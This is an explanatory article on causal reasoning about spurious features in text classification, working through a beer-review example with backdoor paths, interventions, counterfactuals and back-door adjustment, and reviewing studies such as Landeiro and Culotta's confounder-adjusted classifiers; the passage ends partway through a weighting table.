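# Causal reasoning about spurious features in text classification: backdoor paths, counterfactual invariance and the plain-noise view

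## Text classifiers, spurious features and causal graphs

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Developers train it on texts that people have already labelled, and it learns which features correlate with each label. A word that appears mostly in positive reviews becomes evidence for "positive", whether or not it expresses praise. Spurious features are the parts of a text that correlate with the label without determining it, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. To describe how such features arise, and which of them a classifier should ignore, researchers have borrowed the causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the statistics of the 1920s,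 and in particular to the American biologist Sewall Wright.

### Words that go with a label

The simplest classifiers give every word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a text, and take the label from the sign of the total. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted one to sentences from film reviews and looked at the largest weights. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" counted in a film's favour, as they should. So did "Spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films had good reviews. The name of Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films, counted against a film more heavily than the word "failure".

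Weights like these can produce obvious mistakes. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes a classifier that labelled "Really good movie" as negative. "Good" had a weight of 0.231 and "movie" a weight of −0.236, because reviewers in that dataset tended to write "film" in positive reviews and "movie" in negative ones. Larger networks show a similar pattern. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), the pretrained language model RoBERTa, after further training on reviews, represented "Spielberg" much like genuinely positive words.

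An ordinary test will not reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious word such as "Spielberg". Test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts, so the correlation holds in both and the weight on the word improves the score. But the same weight misleads the classifier when a Spielberg film gets a bad review. To measure this effect, Wang and Culotta separated out the sentences in which a spurious word points the wrong way, such as a negative sentence containing "Spielberg". Deleting spurious words improved performance on those sentences by up to 20% for film reviews and up to 30% for reviews of Kindle books. It also lowered performance by about 20% on the sentences where the spurious words had helped, and because there were more of these, the overall score fell. A developer who looks only at the overall score therefore has a reason to keep the spurious words.

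The other standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset, researchers showed image captions to crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. A quick way to write a contradiction is to include "not" or "nobody". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it could not judge whether they followed from the premises. It still got 67% of SNLI right, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. They then tested three of the better systems of the time, which used both sentences, separately on the examples the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. The best of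 the three scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second.

Those systems are out of date, but the dataset is still in use and still contains the cue. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in SNLI's training hypotheses, all labelled as contradictions. "Not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are again the top cues for contradiction in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). MultiNLI, a successor dataset with more varied text, also has few counterexamples. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of the 206,175 examples in one commonly used training set combine a negation word with a hypothesis that follows from the premise. *Learning the Wrong Lessons*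 (2025) reports that large language models also rely on spurious correlations, in this case between sentence structure and subject area, although the researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o and Llama 4 had trained on the data in question and did not test reasoning models.

### The beer review

An annotator rates a beer's appearance as good or bad from this review: "Pours a clear amber with a lasting head. Tastes wonderful, all honey and malt. Brown bottle." Only the first sentence bears on the rating. The remark about taste also predicts it, because a reputable brand tends to make beer that both looks and tastes good. The mention of the brown bottle does not help predict the rating.

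Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, introduced the example with a rating for smell, and Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, changed the rating to one for appearance. With the link strengths they assume, praise for the taste goes with a good appearance rating in about three out of four reviews. This correlation is easily strong enough for training to put weight on "honey" and "malt". The classifier will then misjudge a murky beer that tastes superb, for the same reason it misjudges a bad Spielberg film.

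### Reading a causal graph

Write C for the comments on appearance, S for the comments on taste, N for the remark about the bottle, U for the brand's reputation and Y for the appearance rating. The graph is then

S ← U → C → Y

with N standing apart, joined to nothing. The graph has no loops, so no variable is its own cause. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, point out that an arrow makes only a weak claim, namely that one variable may cause the other. The missing arrows carry the strong claims. Leaving out an arrow from S to Y asserts that the annotator never lets the taste remarks sway the appearance rating. An annotator whom the honey and malt put in a generous mood would make the graph wrong.

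Every path through a causal graph is built from three basic shapes, two of which are the chain and the fork. In a chain, one variable affects another through a middle variable. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, give the example of finals season, which increases bubble tea sales by bringing more students onto campus. Once the number of students is known, knowing the season doesn't help predict sales. In a fork, two variables share a common cause. Feder and colleagues describe hospitals that differ both in how often they see a certain disease and in the boilerplate they paste into patient records. Boilerplate and diagnosis are therefore correlated although neither causes the other, and the correlation disappears within any single hospital. The hospital is a confounder, like the brand's reputation in the beer example.

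Knowing the middle variable removes a correlation in a chain or a fork, but creates one in a collider, where two causes share one effect. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, procrastination and test anxiety both lower exam grades but are otherwise unrelated. Among students with low grades, the two become correlated, because if a student did not procrastinate, something else must explain the low grade, and anxiety becomes more likely.

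The rule of d-separation combines these facts. It applies to two variables and a set of other variables with known values, and it covers every path between the two, whichever way the arrows point. A chain or a fork blocks a path if its middle variable is in the known set. A collider blocks a path unless the collider or a variable downstream of it is in the known set. If every path is blocked, the known set d-separates the two variables, and they are independent given that set in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If a path is open, the two variables are dependent in some distribution that fits the graph, but not necessarily in all of them, because influences along different paths can cancel.

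In the beer graph, a single path joins S to Y, with a fork at U and a chain at C. It is a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into S. When no variables are known, the path is open, so taste comments predict the appearance rating. Knowing C blocks the path, so someone who has read the remarks on appearance can't predict the rating any better by also reading the remarks on taste. Knowing U also blocks it. N has no path to Y.

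### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

A graph by itself settles which variables are independent. For questions about change, causal modelling adds equations. In a structural causal model each variable is a function of its direct causes and of a random term ε that stands for everything the graph leaves out:

U = ε_U,  S = f_S(U, ε_S),  C = f_C(U, ε_C),  Y = f_Y(C, ε_Y)

Observing S does not change the equations. P(Y = good | S = praise) is the share of good appearance ratings among reviews that praise the taste. It is high because those reviews are disproportionately about reputable brands.

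An intervention replaces one of the model's equations. Suppose an editor rewrites all the taste remarks in a random sample of reviews as praise before the annotator sees them. The equation for S becomes S = praise, which removes the arrow from U to S. The probability of a good rating is then written P(Y = good | do(S = praise)), where the do-operator marks a value set from outside. It equals the overall share of good ratings, since the rewritten remarks give no information about the brand. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) draws the same contrast with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Reviewers may like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive sentiment. But swapping "pizza" for "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while swapping "amazing" for "greasy" reverses it.

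A counterfactual concerns one particular case. For example, if a review has bad remarks on appearance and a bad rating, we can ask what rating the same review would have received had the remarks been good. To answer, we infer the random terms for this review, change C while keeping those terms fixed, and compute Y again. Suppose ratings agree with the appearance remarks nine times out of ten. One possible explanation is that nine annotators in ten follow the remarks and one misreads the scale and does the opposite. In that case, this review's annotator follows the remarks, and the rating would certainly have been good. Another is that eight in ten follow the remarks, one always answers "good" and one always answers "bad". The rate of agreement is still nine in ten, and every experiment that sets C at random gives the same result, but this review's annotator may be the one who always answers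 "bad", so the probability of a good rating drops to 8/9.

Counterfactual claims need assumptions that no amount of data can check because, as Feder and colleagues stress, nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same case. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) note in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that a classifier's predictions can keep the same overall distribution under an intervention while failing the stricter requirement that each prediction stay the same. For example, if an edit flips equal numbers of predictions up and down, the overall distribution doesn't change.

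### Measuring how much a feature tells

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), summed over the possible labels. If half of all appearance ratings are good, H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning something else:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If nine in ten ratings agree with the appearance comments, the uncertainty remaining after reading C is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so I(Y; C) is about 0.53 bits. For the bottle, I(Y; N) = 0. Taste comments fall in between, because they are informative about the rating only through C. The formula does not refer to causes, which is a problem for methods that extract a rationale (a short selection of words on which the prediction then rests), since the usual ones choose the words with the most mutual information with the label.

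Gururangan and colleagues used a related quantity, pointwise mutual information, to find the words that predict SNLI's labels. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent, log [P(word, label) / (P(word) P(label))], and mutual information is its average over all combinations. In Román Jaimes's counts, "nobody is" raises the probability of contradiction from about a third to 1, which gives a pointwise mutual information of log₂ 3, or roughly 1.6 bits. Most of the approximately 550,000 training pairs lack the phrase, so it contributes only about 0.005 bits to the average, even though it predicts the label perfectly wherever it occurs.

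### What "noise" means, and the notation

The word "noise" has three unrelated uses in this literature. The most important here is plain noise, a part of the input that is statistically independent of the label, like the brown bottle. In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed treating spurious features as if they were noise in this sense. The proposal is substantive because spurious features such as taste comments are not independent of the rating.

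Label noise means wrong labels. Wang and Culotta gave each sentence of a book review the rating of the whole review, then checked 500 sentences by hand and found 484 labelled correctly; the other 16 are label noise. A spurious correlation can arise without any wrong labels. Every "nobody is" hypothesis in SNLI may well be a true contradiction, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that the problem is the mix of examples, even though no single example is wrong.

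Many authors call the random terms of a structural causal model noise variables. Eisenstein writes them as N, which invites confusion with plain noise, so ε is the safer symbol. ε_Y affects the label by definition, whereas plain noise has nothing to do with the label. An annotator's mistake, however, belongs to both ε_Y and label noise.

The letter Z is even more confusing because papers use it for different things. It stands for the selected rationale in Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper, for an attribute that should not affect the prediction in Veitch and colleagues, and for the confounder in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017). The notation below omits Z. A and S are also easy to confuse. S is a stretch of text, while A is a property that shapes the text, such as whether the reviewer liked the taste.

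| Symbol | Meaning | In the beer review |
|---|---|---|
| X | the whole input text | the review |
| Y | label | appearance rating |
| C | causal features | comments on appearance |
| S | spurious features | comments on taste |
| N | plain noise | the brown bottle |
| U | confounder | the brand's reputation |
| A | attribute that should not matter | whether the reviewer liked the taste |
| R | rationale | the words a model selects to predict from |
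| X−R | the text left after removing R | all the other words |
| ε | random term of a causal model | anything the graph omits, such as a careless annotator |

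## How a backdoor path links a feature to a label

In the beer review, a single backdoor path links the taste remarks to the appearance rating:

S ← U → C → Y

The path is a backdoor path because its first arrow points into the feature, S. Pearl (1995) explains in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* that the name comes from the path entering the feature through the back door.

A backdoor path produces a correlation only when it is open. According to Greenland and Pearl's *Causal Diagrams* (2017), when no variables are known, a backdoor path is open exactly when it contains a common cause of the feature and the label. Here that common cause is the brand's reputation. The appearance remarks have no backdoor path to the rating, because the path back from C leads through U to S, and no arrow goes from S to Y. The correlation between C and Y therefore comes entirely from C's effect on Y,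 and S is correlated with Y without affecting it.

### The beer review in numbers

Liu and colleagues attached probabilities to the arrows in 2023, and Liu and colleagues used the same ones for the appearance rating in 2024. Every variable is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad). Half of the beers come from a reputable brand. The taste remarks match the brand's reputation nine times out of ten, and so do the appearance remarks. The rating matches the appearance remarks nine times out of ten:

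P(U=1) = 0.5

P(S=1 | U=1) = P(S=0 | U=0) = 0.9

P(C=1 | U=1) = P(C=0 | U=0) = 0.9

P(Y=1 | C=1) = P(Y=0 | C=0) = 0.9

By symmetry, half of all reviews praise the taste, half praise the appearance and half receive a good rating. Now take a review that praises the taste. The probability of a good rating follows from the path, one arrow at a time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the brand is reputable:

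P(U=1 | S=1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9

The appearance remarks can be good in two ways. Either the brand is reputable and its beer looks good, as usual, or the brand is not reputable and this beer looks good anyway:

P(C=1 | S=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The rating can also be good in two ways, since the annotator may follow good remarks or depart from bad ones:

P(Y=1 | S=1) = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

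Praise for the taste therefore raises the probability of a good appearance rating from 0.5 to 0.756, and criticism of the taste lowers it to 0.244. The difference between the two is 0.512, or 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. Each arrow on the path contributes a factor of 0.8 because its two ends match with probability 0.9 and differ with probability 0.1. A long path of weak links therefore gives a faint correlation, but strong links reduce it very little. If every arrow held 99 times in 100, praise for the taste would predict a good rating with probability 0.97, nearly as well as the remarks about appearance.

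Rewriting the taste remarks has no such effect. It removes the arrow from U to S, and with it the only path to Y. The brand is still reputable half the time, the appearance remarks are still good half the time, and so is the rating:

P(Y=1 | do(S=1)) = P(Y=1 | do(S=0)) = 0.5

Intervening in the same way on the appearance remarks, the causal feature C, deletes the arrow from U to C and leaves the arrow from C to Y in place. P(Y=1 | do(C=1)) is 0.9, the same as P(Y=1 | C=1).

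### Two ways to block the path

The path from S to Y passes through U and C, and knowing either one blocks it.

| Known about the review | P(Y=1), taste remarks good | P(Y=1), taste remarks bad |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 0.756 | 0.244 |
| the brand is reputable | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| the brand is not reputable | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| the appearance remarks are good | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| the appearance remarks are bad | 0.1 | 0.1 |
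| an editor wrote the taste remarks | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Blocking the path at U requires a record of the brand's reputation, which review datasets seldom contain. If the reputation has been measured, back-door adjustment can use it. Blocking at C requires only the review, so an unobserved confounder need not be measured if the causal words are known. Blocking at C also handles confounders nobody has thought of, such as price or brewing style, provided they affect the rating only through the appearance remarks.

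A developer usually doesn't know which words are causal, though methods for extracting rationales try to identify them. A classifier must also read those words correctly. Suppose it misreads the appearance remarks one time in ten, independently of everything else. When it reads them as good, the true probability of a good rating is about 0.88 if the taste remarks are good and 0.63 if they are bad. The taste remarks are useful again, as a check on the classifier's reading. This is probably one reason classifiers put weight on spurious words even when every causal word is in the input.

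### Selection and direct effects

Selecting which examples enter a dataset can also create a correlation without a causal effect. Veitch and colleagues give examples of both confounding and selection. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may be more likely to mark a review as helpful. The type of product then confounds the sentiment of a review with its helpfulness votes. Their selection example is a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films attract that many, while most romantic comedies do, horror will correlate with high scores in the dataset, even if genre and score are unrelated among films in general.

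Selection works through a collider. Whether a film enters the dataset depends on both its genre and its score, and anyone using the dataset sees only the films that were included. Greenland and Pearl show how strong the effect can be with two independent variables, each 0 or 1. Among the cases where they add up to 1, each variable determines the other.

Something similar could happen to the beer reviews. Suppose that taste remarks and appearance ratings are unrelated, each good half the time, and that a website publishes a review only if at least one of them is good. Among the published reviews, praise for the taste leaves the probability of a good appearance rating at 0.5, while criticism of the taste raises it to 1. Knowing the brand or the appearance remarks would not remove this correlation, because a published review that criticises the taste has a good appearance rating regardless of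 either. A remedy designed for confounding can therefore fail on selection. Greenland and Pearl note that most epidemiologists use "selection bias" for this collider effect, while some writers, especially in econometrics, use the same term for confounding.

A feature may also be correlated with the label because it affects the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast the film title "Titanic" with the word "not". The title can correlate with positive sentiment because search engines return positive reviews for famous films, but replacing it with another title does not change the reviewer's opinion. Adding "not" to a sentence often changes its meaning. Both sources of correlation can occur together. In natural language inference, negation words help make a hypothesis contradict its premise, and crowd workers also used them when asked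 to write contradictions.

A direct effect is hard to detect from observation alone. Suppose that one annotator in five bases the appearance rating on the taste remarks, and that this rating matches the remarks nine times out of ten. The probability of a good rating given praise for the taste rises only from 0.756 to 0.785. The change is much clearer under intervention, where P(Y=1 | do(S=1)) rises from 0.5 to 0.58 and P(Y=1 | do(S=0)) falls from 0.5 to 0.42.

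The confounder may also affect the label directly. In the helpfulness example, book buyers vote more generously whatever the review says, so the product type affects the label without going through the text. The beer graph has no arrow from U to Y, and the result that nobody needs to measure U depends on this. If one annotator in five recognised the brand and rated the beer by its reputation, again matching it nine times in ten, a second backdoor path, S ← U → Y, would open, and knowing C would not block it. Among reviews with good appearance remarks, the probability of a good rating would then be 0.90 with praise for the taste and 0.82 without.

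### When the label comes first

In the beer example, an annotator reads the text and then assigns the label. Helpfulness votes arise in the same way, since site users read a review before they vote on it. Predicting a label that the text causes, as in these two cases, is called prediction in the causal direction. Star ratings cause the text instead, at least in Veitch and colleagues' account, because the reviewer already has an opinion of the film and the text expresses it. Predicting a star rating from the text is therefore prediction in the anti-causal direction.

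Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, propose a rule for telling causal tasks from anti-causal ones. If somebody produced a task's output from its input, or the input from the output, whichever came first is usually the cause. By this rule, parsing, summarisation and information extraction are causal, because people add the annotation or summary to an existing text. Classifying the sentiment of a review, or an attribute of its author, is anti-causal. Some tasks, such as question answering, can be either. For the SQuAD dataset, annotators received a text and wrote a question about it, so the answer came first. Natural Questions began with search queries, so the question came first. Developers often pool datasets like these without considering causal direction.

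Reversing the last arrow of the beer graph gives

S ← U → Y → C

where Y is now the reviewer's own opinion of how the beer looks and C is what the reviewer writes about it. Keep all the links at nine in ten. The backdoor path from S to Y is one arrow shorter, so P(Y=1 | S=1) rises from 0.756 to 0.82. More importantly, C no longer lies on the path, and knowing it does not block anything. When the appearance remarks are good, the probability of a good rating is 0.98 if the taste remarks are good too and only 0.66 if they are bad. A predictor that ignored the taste remarks would be throwing away real information. It might still be right to ignore them, if the brand's reputation will be a poorer guide where the classifier is going to be used, but that is a reason about future data. In the original graph, a perfect reader of C had nothing to gain from S in the first place.

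The term "causal features" also no longer fits well. Editing the appearance remarks after the review is written doesn't change what the reviewer thought of the beer, so P(Y=1 | do(C=1)) is 0.5, the same as for the taste remarks. Intervening on the text therefore no longer distinguishes C from S. They differ in whether the label affects them. If the reviewer had thought worse of the beer's looks, C would have changed but S would not.

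In the anti-causal direction, the text also contains colliders. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres. If so, whether a review mentions him depends on both the film's genre and its quality, and a classifier that has seen his name can use genre to guess the rating, even if genre and rating are unrelated overall. For reasons like this, the causal and anti-causal directions imply different independence conditions for a classifier that should ignore genre.

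It is less clear which graph suits the actual beer data. Liu and colleagues describe annotators who assign the label after looking at the relevant comments. But the reviews come from the website BeerAdvocate, where users write the text and rate the sensory aspects themselves, according to *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012). By Jin and colleagues' classification, this looks anti-causal. The causal graph could still be right for a reviewer who writes tasting notes first and works out the scores from them, but the finished review does not show which came first.

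In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to infer from reviews whether the text or the rating came first. They scored the sentiment of every sentence in a review and compared the star rating with two averages. If the rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, they inferred that the reviewer had weighed the points before settling on a rating. If it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they inferred that the rating came first, because psychologists have found that people's quick judgements of an experience depend heavily on its peak and end. On this measure, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews.

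Those percentages are uncertain. The researchers could not ask the reviewers, and their method assigns every review to one direction or the other, even when the two averages are close. A reviewer who had already decided on four stars could easily write a text whose sentences average four. Still, many review datasets probably mix the two directions, in which case no single graph fits them.

Jin and colleagues argue that it matters in practice whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Their argument rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that how a cause comes about carries no information about how it produces its effect. Semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled texts to the training data, can test this. Unlabelled texts show which texts are common. If the text causes the label, that carries no information about how annotators label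 a text, so the extra texts should not help, but they may help if the label causes the text. In the published results the researchers collected, the average improvement was 0.04% across 55 causal cases and 1.70% across 50 anti-causal ones. For domain adaptation, where a model trained on one kind of text is adjusted to another, the principle predicts larger gains in causal cases, and the average gains were 5.18 in 22 causal cases and 1.26 in 11 anti-causal ones.

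The pattern fits the theory, but the causal and anti-causal groups contain different tasks, and other differences between those tasks might explain the gap. Jin and colleagues also warn that uneven research effort and selection bias may have exaggerated it. In a separate experiment, they used the same text in both directions. They encrypted English sentences with a simple letter substitution and lightly corrupted one side, which counted as the effect. Extra unlabelled text added about 38 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, when the model predicted cause from effect, but only 2 to 4 points when it predicted effect from cause. However, the extra training consisted of restoring corrupted text, which is similar to predicting the clean side from the corrupted side, so part of the difference may come from that similarity.

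Their practical advice to record the causal direction when collecting the data is easier to accept. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats it. Recording the direction at that stage takes almost no effort, and Lyu and colleagues' attempt shows how hard it is to reconstruct later.

### What the graph takes for granted

Every probability above depends on a graph that somebody drew. Pearl states explicitly that his method only works out what follows from the assumptions in a diagram and does not check them.

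One assumption is that the text divides cleanly into C, S and N. In the beer review each has its own sentence, but a phrase like "a lovely beer" might refer to looks, taste or both. Veitch and colleagues divide the text by causal role instead of by words, and they allow for a part that the unwanted attribute influences and that also influences the label. If the attribute is sentiment and the label is helpfulness, a very enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review, which other users would find more helpful. The extra detail comes from the sentiment and is also a legitimate reason for a helpful vote, and no list of spurious words would capture it.

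Whether a feature belongs to S or N can also change without any change in the text. Liu and colleagues observed in 2023 that material irrelevant to the question can correlate with the label through a confounder of its own. For example, if reputable brewers preferred brown bottles, the remark about the bottle would be a spurious feature.

The other assumption is that the arrows are right, which data can partly test. The original beer graph implies that taste remarks are uninformative about the label once the appearance remarks are known. If they turn out to be informative, something is wrong, but the cause could be a direct effect of the taste remarks, an annotator who knows the brand, selection, a reversed arrow between text and label, or a poor reading of the appearance remarks.

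Even a perfect fit would not prove the graph. Consider a rival in which praise for the taste builds the brand's reputation, and the reputation then colours what people write about the beer's looks:

S → U → C → Y

With the same nine-in-ten links, this rival graph gives every combination of S, U, C and Y the same probability as the original. The two graphs therefore can't be told apart from any dataset, however large, even one that records the brand's reputation for every beer. But in the rival graph the taste remarks affect the rating, and P(Y=1 | do(S=1)) is 0.756 instead of 0.5. Choosing between these two numbers requires either knowing how the reviews came about or rewriting the taste remarks and collecting new ratings.

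## Correcting for a known confounder: back-door adjustment

Suppose that someone has recorded, for every beer, whether its brand is reputable. It is then possible to work out the effect of the taste remarks on the appearance rating without rewriting any reviews. Back-door adjustment looks at each kind of brand separately and then averages over the overall mix of brands:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u)

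For reviews that praise the taste, the probability of a good appearance rating is 0.82 among reputable brands and 0.18 among the others. Half of the beers come from each kind of brand, so

P(Y=1 | do(S=1)) = 0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.5

An editor would find the adjusted probability by rewriting the remarks. The ordinary conditional probability averages the same two numbers but weights them by P(u | x), the mix of brands among reviews that praise the taste. Nine in ten of those reviews concern reputable brands, so the conditional probability is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. For the appearance remarks, the probability of a good rating is 0.9 for both kinds of brand, so adjustment leaves it at 0.9.

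The formula gives a causal effect only if U satisfies the back-door criterion, which requires that U block every back-door path from x to y and not lie downstream of x. In the rival graph S → U → C → Y, the reputation lies downstream of the taste remarks. The formula still returns 0.5 there, although the true effect is 0.756.

### From a formula to a classifier

Landeiro and Culotta used the formula to build a text classifier, to their knowledge for the first time, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016). One task was to predict from a Twitter user's messages whether the user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. If most of the New Yorkers in the training data are men, an ordinary classifier learns to treat words that women use more often as evidence for Los Angeles, and it makes mistakes on data with a different gender mix.

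Their method requires the confounder for the training examples but not for the new ones. It has four steps:

1. Give each training user two extra features besides the words. One takes the value v if the user is a woman and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for men.
2. Fit a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, with a penalty on large weights.
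3. Count the shares of women and men in the training data.
4. For a new user, compute the probability of New York twice, once as if the user were a woman and once as if the user were a man, and average the two using the shares from step 3.

Two extra features can matter among roughly 22,000 words because, as Landeiro and Culotta explain, the penalty on weights makes features compete. If gender predicts the city well, the model relies on the gender features for much of what it would otherwise infer from "makeup" and "bestie", so the weights on those words shrink. Raising v from 1 to 10 strengthens this effect, because the gender feature can then have the same influence with a smaller weight, which incurs less penalty. When nine in ten New Yorkers in the training data were male, setting v to 10 pushed the weights of the most gendered words close to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept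 most of theirs.

Adjustment also corrected some weights that had the wrong sign. A word can be associated with New York in the whole dataset but with Los Angeles among men and among women separately, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Under ordinary training, the share of such words grew quickly as the confounding got stronger, but it stayed roughly constant under adjustment with v = 10.

### Accuracy when the confounder shifts

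To test the method, Landeiro and Culotta needed training and test sets in which gender and city were linked differently. They started with 6,000 users, split equally among the combinations of gender and city. By leaving some users out, they could set the share of New Yorkers among men anywhere from 10% to 90%, separately for training and testing, without changing any labels or the overall shares of men and New Yorkers.

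The accuracy of ordinary logistic regression fell from about 85% to 60% as the mismatch grew. Adjustment with v = 10 stayed near 80%, beating ordinary regression by about 20 points under large mismatches and the weaker v = 1 version by about 15 points. The only other method that did about as well was the simplest one, which discards training examples until every combination of city and gender is equally common.

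That method did badly on film reviews, where the task was to predict whether a review was positive and the confounder was whether the film was horror. Only about 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing the groups meant discarding most of the data, and accuracy was around ten points lower than with the other methods. Adjustment was again the most robust, though the differences were small because there were too few horror films for the confounder to have much effect.

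These shifts were artificial. In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) also tested a natural one. They predicted the party of US Congress members from their tweets, and the confounder was whether a tweet concerned healthcare. They trained on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested on periods up to August 2016. The correlation between topic and party drifted by as much as 0.4, far less than in the Twitter experiment. Ordinary regression's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, still dropped from 0.785 to 0.64. Adjustment did about 8 points better at the largest shift.

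### When adjustment makes things worse

Adjustment discards information that helps prediction as long as the confounder behaves as it did in training. With no shift, the stronger version lost about 2 points on the Twitter task. Landeiro and Culotta compared adjustment with ordinary regression at a total of 32 levels of shift across the Twitter and film experiments. Adjustment did better at 19 of them and ordinary regression at 8, with no significant difference at the other 5.

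Back-door adjustment can also hurt performance when there is a shift. In an experiment on Yelp reviews that adjusted for two confounders at once, adjusting for the type of business improved F1 by up to 20% in relative terms, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender slightly reduced it. The reason seems to be that the text reveals little about gender. A classifier trained to predict gender from a review reached an F1 of only 0.64. In a linear model, the bias from leaving out a confounder is the strength of its link to the label multiplied by the strength of its link to the text. If the link to the text is close to zero, there is almost no bias to remove, and the extra features only encourage overfitting.

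The direction of the shift matters too. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, combined clinical notes from the University of Washington with notes from MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients, and trained classifiers to detect drug abuse. In training, half of the Washington notes and a fifth of the MIMIC notes were positive. When more of the positive test notes came from MIMIC, adjustment improved the area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) by up to 0.04 with word lists and 0.06 with sentence embeddings. When more came from Washington, the unadjusted classifier was better by 0.01 to 0.02, because a shift towards Washington strengthens the training correlation and a classifier that relies on it does better. It is therefore better not to adjust for a correlation that is expected to strengthen,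 but people rarely know this in advance.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, include back-door adjustment among nineteen methods, some of which penalise dependence between the prediction and the confounder. They report that simply removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline, much as the balanced Twitter sample suggested ten years earlier.

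Work on large language models has borrowed the idea more loosely. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) estimates which events a text mentions and then intervenes on them, an approach it describes as similar in spirit to back-door adjustment. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) rules out back-door adjustment because its confounder is an unobservable bias inside the model. It uses front-door adjustment instead, which relies on a variable on the causal path between input and output. Back-door adjustment can also guide the choice of a rationale.

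### What "the effect of a word" means

Landeiro and Culotta did not claim to estimate causal effects. They wrote in 2016 that it would be "strange to assert" that using a term causes someone to have a class label. For example, adding "brooklyn" to a tweet doesn't change where its author lives. Taken literally, every word has zero effect on the author's city, so a classifier built on these effects would have no useful features.

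In the anti-causal version of the beer example, S ← U → Y → C, editing the appearance remarks has no effect on the rating, and P(Y=1 | do(C=1)) is 0.5. The adjustment formula instead gives 0.988 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.74. This is a wrong estimate of the effect because the arrow from Y to C is itself a back-door path from C, and no measurement of the brand can block it. The result is still sensible as a predictor, since it uses the appearance remarks and ignores the taste remarks, for which the formula gives 0.5.

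I think the best way to read the adjusted number is as a prediction that ignores whatever the text reveals about the confounder.

An ordinary classifier infers the source of a text from its wording and then applies that source's label frequencies. Tan and colleagues separate these two steps. Adjustment replaces the inferred source with the overall mix of sources. For the classifier that misreads the appearance remarks one time in ten, the earlier probabilities when it reads them as good were 0.88 if the taste remarks are good and 0.63 if they are bad. Adjusting for the brand changes both to 0.70. This is a worse estimate for the training population, but it no longer depends on the taste remarks.

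### Weighting instead of averaging

Inverse propensity weighting changes how much each training example counts. A propensity is the probability that an example has the feature value it has, and each example counts in inverse proportion to it, so rare combinations count for more. In the version that Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, derive, the propensity is P(s | y), the share of examples with a given label that have a given spurious feature. With two possible values of S, the weight is 1 / (2 × P(s | y)). For 1,000 beer reviews this gives:

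| Taste remarks | Appearance rating | Reviews | P(s \| y) | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 378 | 0.756 | 0.66 | 250 |
| bad | good | 122 | 0.244 | 2.05 | 250 |
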